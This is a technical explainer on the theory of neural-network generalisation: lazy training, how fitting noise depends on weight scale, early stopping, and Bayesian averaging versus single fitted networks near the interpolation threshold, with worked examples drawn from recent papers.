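A network can fit its training data with only tiny changes to its weights if a large factor multiplies its output. For example, suppose the function s(exp(wx) − 1) is trained on a single sample with input 1 and target 1, where s is fixed and only w is trained, starting from zero. An exact fit requires exp(w) = 1 + 1/s.

| Factor s | Fitted w | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 2 |
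|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1 | 2.01 |

Near w = 0 the function is approximately swx, which is linear in w. This linear version fits the sample with w = 1/s and returns 2 at x = 2. The larger s is, the less w has to move, and the closer the trained function is to the linear one. Training is called lazy when the weights move so little that the network stays nearly linear in them.

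As with the large starting weights studied by Ba and colleagues, the Jacobian then replaces Φ, and gradient descent ends near the exact fit with the smallest total squared change in the weights.

Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, adapt an earlier theorem to give conditions under which gradient descent reaches zero training error on n samples with d-dimensional inputs. Their network has 2N hidden units in pairs. The two units in a pair start with the same hidden weights and have fixed output weights s/√N and −s/√N, so the network's output starts at zero. If Nd exceeds n by a factor of a sufficiently large power of log(Nd), and s is at least a constant times n/√(Nd), then with high probability the training error falls to zero exponentially fast. For still larger s, the trained network makes nearly the same predictions as a trained linear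 approximation of the network around its initial weights. The theorem requires an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU.

When s is of order 1, as is common in practice, the guarantee requires Nd to be well above both n² and n⁵/d⁴. For 10,000 samples with 784 inputs, that means more than about 340,000 hidden units, ignoring constants, whereas Nd exceeds n with 13. Montanari and Zhong suspect that this gap comes from the method of proof. Earlier results were weaker, and the first proof of this kind, from 2018, required a width proportional to n⁶.

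### The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel

Multiplying the Jacobian by its transpose gives an n × n matrix called the kernel, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the Jacobian. Under lazy training, the training error in a direction with eigenvalue μ shrinks like exp(−μt), where t is the training time. Reducing it a hundredfold takes until t = 4.6 if μ is 1 and t = 460 if μ is 0.01. If μ is zero, the error in that direction never shrinks, and the linear network cannot fit most targets.

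The rank argument for trained hidden weights shows that all n eigenvalues are positive for generic data once Nd is at least n, but they could still be minute. Montanari and Zhong prove that the smallest one stays away from zero once Nd is well above n, or more precisely once

Nd/(log Nd)^C ≥ n

for some constant C. The linear network can then fit arbitrary targets, and can do so at a reasonable speed.

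For n well below d², the smallest eigenvalue approaches the variance of g′(z), where z is standard normal. For ReLU, g′(z) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so this variance is ¼. The average eigenvalue in the same scaling is about ½, so gradient descent fits even the slowest direction at about half the average rate. By contrast, a square matrix of random features usually has a singular value close to zero.

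This stronger conclusion requires stronger assumptions about the data. Montanari and Zhong draw the inputs independently and uniformly from a sphere of radius √d, and the initial hidden weights uniformly from a sphere of radius 1. The number of samples must be at least of order d and not too close to d², d³ or a higher integer power of d. The activation function must not be a polynomial of low degree. The theorem does not directly cover photographs and digits, because they are not spread evenly over a sphere. It also does not determine the exact threshold, because it includes a logarithmic factor.

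Their experiment with ReLU and 20 inputs suggests that the factor is unnecessary. As Nd passed n, the kernel abruptly became invertible and the training error fell to zero. The test error peaked at the same point and fell as either the width or the number of samples moved away from it. With 444 samples, Nd equals n at about 22 hidden units, whereas the test error of a random-features model, which trains only the output weights, would peak at 444 units.

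### Test error after a lazy fit

Montanari and Zhong's result on test error holds for any target function with finite variance, plus independent noise. When Nd is well above n, the exact fit with the smallest change in the weights has nearly the same test error as an infinitely wide network and as ridge regression on polynomials of the inputs. These polynomials have degree 1 when n lies between d and d², degree 2 when n lies between d² and d³, and so on.

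The ridge penalty is implicit and comes from the units themselves, as in very wide random-feature networks. Here it comes from the high-degree parts of the units' outputs, which fit the noise at each training sample but contribute little to predictions elsewhere.

Suppose the target is a linear function with variance 1, the noise has variance 0.25, and there are 4,000 samples of 500 inputs. For a very wide ReLU network, the formula gives an expected error of about 0.043, excluding the noise in the new target. Ordinary linear regression, which averages the noise out, gives 0.036. The lazy network therefore predicts almost as well as linear regression, even though it reproduces all 4,000 noisy targets. Montanari and Zhong also trained a real two-layer network on linear data, with specially chosen starting weights, and its test error agreed well with the theory.

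A lazy network, however, misses most structure beyond the polynomial degree. In the experiment with 20 inputs, the target depended on a single direction in the input space and included a term of degree 4. The test error stayed well above zero even with about d² samples. A network that turned its hidden weights towards this direction could do much better.

### The weight scale needed to fit noise

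Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study networks whose hidden weights are free to turn. The output is an average over the units,

f(x) = [a₁ g(w₁·x) + … + a_N g(w_N·x)]/N,

and every wᵢ keeps length 1. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The ratio α = n/(Nd) is the number of samples per hidden weight, so a small α means many weights per sample.

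Suppose first that the targets are pure noise ε with variance σ². If the network fits them exactly, its outputs equal the noise, and the average of εⱼ f(xⱼ) over the samples is about σ². This puts a lower limit on the output weights:

- Since f is an average over units, the average of εⱼ f(xⱼ) is at most the mean size of the output weights times the largest match between the noise and any single unit.
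- For a linear unit w·x, that largest match is the length of the vector (ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ)/n. The vector has d coordinates with variance σ²/n each, so its length is about σ√(d/n).
- A non-linear unit changes this by at most a constant factor L, which depends on the activation function.

The mean size of the output weights must therefore be at least

(σ/L)√(n/d) = (σ/L)√(αN).

With α = 0.3 and σ = L = 1, this is 5.5 for 100 units and 55 for 10,000. The Gaussian complexity of a class of networks is the largest average match it can reach with random noise, and the bound on it goes back to a 1996 theorem by Bartlett. Bubeck and colleagues found a lower limit on total weight that has the same order after adjusting for input length, which is 1 in their case and about √d here.

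Fitting noise requires large enough output weights, but training must also find the right directions for the hidden weights. Montanari and Urbani fix all the output weights at γ√N and train only the hidden weights. For α below 1, they calculate a critical value of γ above which training drives the error to zero and below which the error levels off at a positive value. This critical value rises with α and is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. Training slows down near the transition. In their numerical solutions, the time to reach negligible error grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance between α and its critical value.

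If the output weights stay at 1 instead of growing with √N, adding units soon stops helping. For one activation function and noise of variance 1, Montanari and Urbani estimate that very wide networks fit pure noise only if n/d is below about 1.18. By this estimate, a network with 100 inputs and 10,000 units could not be trained to fit 200 noisy targets, although it has a million hidden weights. The theorems on memory capacity do not apply to this network because they allow arbitrarily large output weights.

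### From learning features to fitting noise

If training also adjusts the output weights, they can start small and grow. Montanari and Urbani use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and scale time so that, for a given α, the time needed to learn a simple pattern does not depend on the width.

By a rough estimate, gradient descent takes a time of order N to fit noise. Each output weight grows at α times the match between its unit's outputs and the remaining errors. For pure noise, this match is at most about Lσ√(d/n), so the growth rate is of order 1/√N. At that rate, the weights need a time of order N to reach the required size, which is of order √N.

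The detailed calculation agrees with this estimate. At times of order √N, the hidden weights change direction substantially, but the training error hardly changes. At times of order N, the output weights reach the required scale and the error falls to zero. The output weights stop growing close to the critical value for fixed output weights, so training reaches an exact fit at nearly the smallest scale that permits one. A network that starts above the critical value fits the noise at times of order 1, and its output weights hardly change. Training therefore favors small output weights only when they start small.

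Real targets usually contain a pattern as well as noise. Montanari and Urbani let the target be φ(u·x) plus noise, where u is an unknown vector of length 1 and φ is a non-linear function. Here, learning the features means turning the hidden weight vectors towards u. The table shows training that starts from small output weights, with α = 0.3, in the simplest case, where φ is the activation function. The alignment is the component of each hidden weight vector along u.

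| Training time | Output weights | Alignment with u | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Rises towards 1 | Falls | Falls with the training error |
| Between 1 and N | Grow, but stay well below √N | Stays near 1 | Falls slowly | Roughly constant |
| Order N and later | Order √N | Falls to order 1/√N | Falls to zero | Rises |

By the end of the early period, the test error is close to the noise variance, the lowest possible value. Further training can only make the predictions worse, and in the late period it also undoes the alignment, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning.

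In one of the paper's cases, the target has a linear part with variance 0.9, a cubic part with variance 0.167, and noise with variance 0.09. The network's linear part is proportional to av, where a is the output weight and v is the alignment, and its cubic part is proportional to av³. In the late period, av stays close to 1. With 100 units, a might be 10 and v 0.1, so av is still 1 but av³ has dropped to 0.01. The network keeps the linear part of the target and loses about 99% of the cubic part.

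The missing cubic part alone raises the test error from 0.09 to about 0.26, and the fitted noise adds more. The final error equals that of a method whose features do not depend on the data. A network that starts with output weights of order √N reaches a similar result without learning u. It fits the linear part almost immediately, and then its hidden weights turn at right angles to u to fit the rest as if it were noise. Montanari and Urbani call this a lazy start, but at a constant α the hidden weights still move by an amount comparable to their length, so the network does not stay linear in them.

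With such an initialization, networks of moderate width ended with a lower test error than the infinite-width limit when α was 0.3 and the activation function had a quadratic part. These networks probably keep enough alignment, of order 1/√N, to learn some of the target's quadratic part.

### How much of this is proved

Montanari and Urbani prove that, under gradient flow from small output weights, the gap between test and training error at time t is at most of order (1 + t)²/√N, so overfitting cannot begin before times of order N^(1/4). They also prove that, up to times of order (log N)^(1/3), the network closely follows the simple equations that describe feature learning. For 10,000 units, ignoring constants, the first result rules out overfitting up to a time of about 10, whereas the calculation predicts that it begins at a time of order 10,000. The proof gives a much earlier time because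 it uses a cruder bound on how fast the output weights grow.

The results on the critical weight scale, the late exact fit and the loss of features depend on an approximation. Montanari and Urbani treat the error on each sample as a random function of the weights and replace it with a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. They then use dynamical mean field theory, a technique from statistical physics, to derive equations for very large n and d, and solve them numerically for increasing widths. The derivation is not rigorous, and they infer the limits for large N partly because curves for different widths nearly coincide after rescaling.

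Their simulations make the approximation more credible. They trained real two-layer networks by stochastic gradient descent on data with 200 inputs and α = 0.3, or 60 samples per hidden unit, and compared the weights and errors with the calculated curves. They report that the theory describes real networks well, and they also describe the agreement for pure noise as quantitative, despite the Gaussian approximation and the different training method. But they tested only normally distributed inputs and very simple targets. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent directly and also finds a case in which the alignment first rises and then slowly falls to zero.

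### Early stopping

Early stopping takes advantage of the delay between learning the pattern and fitting the noise. In a linear model it acts much like a ridge penalty. If gradient flow starts from zero and minimises half the sum of squared errors, then by time t it has fitted a share

1 − exp(−s²t)

of the targets' component in a direction with singular value s. For singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, stopping at t = 1 gives shares of 1.00, 0.63 and 0.01. The earlier ridge example with λ = 1 gave 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01.

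Early stopping can remove the peak in test error because the peak comes from huge weights in the directions with the smallest singular values, and those directions take longest to fit. In a typical 100 × 100 Gaussian matrix, gradient descent fits the direction with the largest singular value roughly 130,000 times faster than the one with the smallest. Spigler and colleagues saw their peak vanish when they used the lowest test error reached during training. They trained every layer, so the linear formula is only a guide to their networks, but Montanari and Urbani's calculation shows a similar delay when the hidden weights can change direction.

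In that calculation, the best time to stop is at the end of the early period. At a fixed α, wider networks start to overfit later, leaving more time to stop safely. But keeping α fixed also requires more samples as N grows, so this does not show that extra units alone prevent overfitting. The learning time is roughly proportional to 1/α and the time needed to fit noise is roughly proportional to N, so the second divided by the first scales as αN = n/d. On this estimate, the safe period depends on the number of samples per input dimension, not on the width.

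A network can therefore be well above the threshold size and still be far from an exact fit. At α = 0.3 there are more than three hidden weights per sample, enough for an ordinary two-layer network with a smooth activation function to fit any targets on generic inputs. Yet the training error stays near the noise level for most of the time before N, and it may never reach zero if the output weights are small and fixed. This supports defining the threshold by the whole training procedure, as Nakkiran and colleagues do. If Belkin and colleagues had trained their digit networks for far fewer epochs, they would probably have observed the threshold at a larger width.

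## Averaging over many fitted networks near the threshold

Every prediction so far has come from a single fitted network, so the peak in test error might come from the network's size or from relying on one fit when the data are compatible with many. With fixed hidden weights and N = n, only one exact fit exists, so averaging over exact fits changes nothing. Averaging can help in that case only if it includes networks that miss the training targets, like those produced by ridge regression and early stopping. Bayesian prediction includes such networks in its average.

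### Bayesian prediction

Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by the probability of the observed targets under that setting. Rescaling these products gives the posterior, the probability of each setting given the data. The prediction for a new input is the network's output averaged over the posterior.

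Take one sample with target 1 and one hidden unit whose output on that sample is 0.1. An exact fit needs an output weight of 10. Suppose the prior for the weight a is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The posterior is then proportional to

exp(−a²/2) × exp(−(1 − 0.1a)²/2).

At a = 10 the second factor is at its maximum, but the first is about 10⁻²². The posterior mean is only 0.099 because such a small output gives almost no information about the weight.

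For a network with many units, fixed hidden weights and a normal prior on the output weights, the posterior mean is the ridge solution with penalty λ = Nσ²/S. This is the penalty that was best in the Gaussian model, except that S is now the prior's expected sum of squared output weights. In the earlier example with 100 samples and 100 units, the expected error was about 1.8 for this ridge solution and infinite for the exact fit.

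A single network drawn at random from the posterior also avoids the peak. If the prior and the noise variance are correct, the true weights and the drawn weights are independent draws from the same posterior. Let V be the posterior variance of the output at a new input. The expected squared error is then V for the full posterior average, 2V for a single draw, and V(1 + 1/s) for an average of s draws. In the example, this gives 3.6 for one draw and 2.0 for eight. Using one network instead of the full average doubles the expected error at every width, so it can't produce the peak on its own. The exact fit does so badly because its weights are very implausible under the posterior.

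If the prior and noise variance are correct, the expected squared error of the Bayesian average also cannot peak as the number of samples grows. The Bayesian average has the lowest expected squared error of any prediction rule, and since one possible rule is to ignore the added sample, adding it cannot raise that minimum. The same is not true of least squares, as seen in the Gaussian model.

### A student and a teacher with the same design

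Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, study Bayesian prediction when the hidden weights are also unknown. The targets are the outputs of a two-layer teacher network with random weights, plus noise. The student network has the same width and activation function, and is given the noise variance and the distribution of the teacher's weights, but not the weights themselves. Each input has d independent standard normal entries. The width N is proportional to d and the number of samples to d², so samples and parameters are comparable in number.

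In one example, ReLU networks have d = 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, all output weights equal 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The teacher's output splits into parts of different degree in the inputs. The linear part has 150 coefficients, the quadratic part 11,325 and the cubic part 573,800. A sample of order d² is large enough to learn the linear part and much of the quadratic part, but far too small to learn the cubic coefficients separately. However, all these coefficients depend on the same 11,250 hidden weights, so a student that finds the weights learns every part at once.

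This produces two phases:

- With fewer samples, the student learns a quadratic approximation of the teacher, and the higher-degree parts act as noise. The error falls slowly. It is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are normal or take only the values 1 and −1, as long as their mean is 0 and their variance 1. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase.
- With more samples, the student's units align with individual units of the teacher. The error is lower, falls faster and depends on the distribution of the teacher's weights. This is the specialisation phase.

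In the ReLU example, the change is abrupt and comes at n/d² ≈ 5.54, or about 125,000 samples. This is 11 samples per hidden weight, far above the interpolation threshold, which is near 11,000 samples by parameter count. The error drops at the transition. For tanh, which has no quadratic part, the error is constant until then. The optimal error therefore has no peak at the interpolation threshold or anywhere else.

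Unequal output weights split the transition into several. In Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, the student first learns the units with the largest output weights, because they affect the targets most. Output weights of two different sizes give two transitions, and normally distributed output weights give an unlimited sequence of them.

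These results come from the replica method and an assumption that the outputs of networks drawn from the posterior are jointly normal. Simulations agree closely with the predicted errors, but the formulas may not be exact for every activation function. For g(t) = t² with normal weights, the equations appear to predict alignment in some narrow networks where a rigorous result rules it out. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, suspect numerical error may be responsible, and conjecture that the theory is exact for activation functions without a quadratic part.

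The calculation also does not cover a task that stays fixed as the width changes, which is the usual setting for a double descent plot. The teacher always has the same width as the student, so changing the width changes the task. The Gaussian model does keep the task fixed, and in that model the best ridge penalty at each width removed the peak.

### Why algorithms can miss the better solution

The specialised solution can dominate the posterior and still be impractical to find. Barbier and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the space of weights and, if run long enough, visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. When started near the teacher's weights, which requires knowing the answer, the sampler followed the specialised solution. When started from random weights, it quickly reached the error of the universal phase and then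 stalled. If the output weights took only a few values, the time needed to escape grew exponentially with d.

The universal solution is metastable, meaning that small changes to the weights don't lead away from it even though a better solution exists. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, also took exponentially long in the cases where it found the specialised solution. When the teacher's hidden weights were 1 or −1, sampling from a random start never found the specialised solution. The evidence is less clear for normally distributed output weights, where learning seems easier.

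A faster algorithm reaches the error of the universal phase for any number of samples, but by design it cannot align with individual units. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* for the activation g(t) = t², where alignment is unnecessary and the algorithm is optimal. They too found that the optimal error with noisy targets falls smoothly as samples are added.

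### Averaging runs of gradient descent

Maillard and colleagues also tested whether averaging ordinary training runs could replace Bayesian sampling. They took a network with half as many hidden units as inputs, trained its hidden weights by gradient descent from 64 random starts, and averaged the outputs.

Without noise, a single run of gradient descent had almost exactly twice the optimal error, and the average over many runs came very close to the optimum. A draw from the posterior also has twice the optimal error, and Maillard and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent samples the posterior here. The error reaches zero at n/d² = 0.375. Counting parameters gives the same number. The network has Nd weights, but rotating the units among themselves leaves the output unchanged, which removes about N²/2 degrees of freedom.

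With noise, averaging no longer reached the optimum. In their example, once n/d² exceeded about 0.3, all starting weights led to the same function, so the average was no better than a single run. Averaging helps only while different starting weights lead to different predictions, so it cannot correct an error that all the runs share, such as fitting the same noise.

### Convolutional networks with noisy labels

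*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) compares single networks with a Bayesian average. Cheng and Spiegel trained convolutional networks on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs after replacing 20% of the labels with random classes. Because the networks have five layers, their widths and losses do not carry over to two-layer networks.

At each width they trained eight networks by stochastic gradient descent, with no weight decay. For the Bayesian average, they used a normal prior and ran eight chains of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every training step, scaled so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at a minimum. Each chain ran for 200,000 steps. They took ten sets of predicted class probabilities from the second half of each chain, so the average covered 80 networks.

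The single networks had a clear peak in test loss near the width where their training loss approached zero, but the average over many networks had no pronounced peak. The loss was cross-entropy, which is ln(1/p) for an image whose observed label gets probability p.

Cheng and Spiegel then randomized every label in both the training and test sets. The best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303. At width 14, where a network has about 76,000 parameters, the single networks had a mean loss of 8.659, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 5,800 for the observed label. The average of the networks had a loss of 2.303.

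### Four parts of the test loss

To interpret this gap, Cheng and Spiegel use the theory of universal compression, which studies codes that work well for every source in a class. A predictor that gives an outcome probability p can encode it in ln(1/p) units, so a poor prediction means a long code. They bound the excess test loss, the amount above the lowest possible loss, by the sum of four terms:

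- Approximation and shift is the single fit's excess loss on the true source minus its excess loss on the closest source the network can represent. It is zero if the network can represent the truth.
- Batch regret is the smallest excess loss that any method can guarantee for every source in the class.
- Prior cost is the additional worst-case loss that comes from the chosen prior.
- The last term is the largest amount, over all sources in the class, by which the single fit's loss exceeds that of the Bayesian average.

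Batch regret can only rise as the class of networks grows, so it cannot explain the second descent. With random labels the first term is zero, because a network whose final layer is all zeros gives every class a probability of 0.1. The measured gap of 6.356 between the single networks and the average therefore suggests that the last term is responsible. The last term also peaked in a small histogram model where every term could be calculated.

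The bound also applies to two-layer networks, because it assumes nothing about the architecture. But it is an inequality, and Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate batch regret or prior cost for the image networks. The measured gap is a lower bound on the last term only if the chains sample the posterior correctly. Longer chains and smaller steps changed the average's loss by at most 0.019, which is reassuring but does not prove that the sampling is correct.

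### Averaging or avoiding the noise

The comparison changes two things at once. The Bayesian prediction averages many networks, and those networks come from a procedure that does not push the training loss to zero. The loss of a single draw from a chain would separate these effects, but Cheng and Spiegel compare only the averages.

Judging by the random-label result, a single draw would probably have shown no peak either. If each of the 80 networks had memorised its labels and been certain of some random class for every test image, their average would have had a loss of about 2.36, even with independent guesses. The measured loss matches ln 10 (about 2.303) to three decimal places, so the individual networks must already have given nearly equal probabilities to all classes. In this experiment, most of the improvement seems to come from not memorising the labels.

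Averages of networks trained without the added noise support this reading. Cheng and Spiegel averaged up to 64 such networks, with a slightly different architecture, trained on the data with 20% random labels. When they averaged 32 or more, the classification error fell steadily as the width grew. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks lowered the peak but did not remove it. Ordinary ensembles therefore only partly remedy the problem, and training them takes a lot of compute.

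### What the average assumes

Averaging over a posterior removes the peak only if the assumptions behind the posterior are reasonable. The Gaussian model shows how much this depends on the noise variance that the Bayesian calculation assumes. The table varies only that assumed variance, with 100 samples, 100 units, S = 5 and a true noise variance of 1.

| Assumed noise variance | Expected error of the Bayesian average |
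|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.01 | about 11 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 |

If we assume no noise, the posterior contains only the exact fit, so its average is the least-squares solution. With an assumed noise variance of 0.01, the error is 11 at 100 units, compared with about 1.0 at 50 units and 3.5 at 200. The error peaks again at 100 units even though the prediction still averages over the whole posterior.

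Barbier and colleagues give their student the exact noise variance, prior and teacher design, which no practitioner has. Cheng and Spiegel's prior also suits their random-label test unusually well, because it centres the final layer's weights on zero, the value that gives the best possible prediction.

A single fit can do well if its assumptions about noise are right. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. They sample weights with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), where the loss includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared hidden weights. As β grows, the samples concentrate on the weights with the lowest loss, so the Bayesian average becomes a single fit. With well-chosen weight decay, that fit can approach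 the optimal Bayesian error, even though the student does not use the teacher's true prior.
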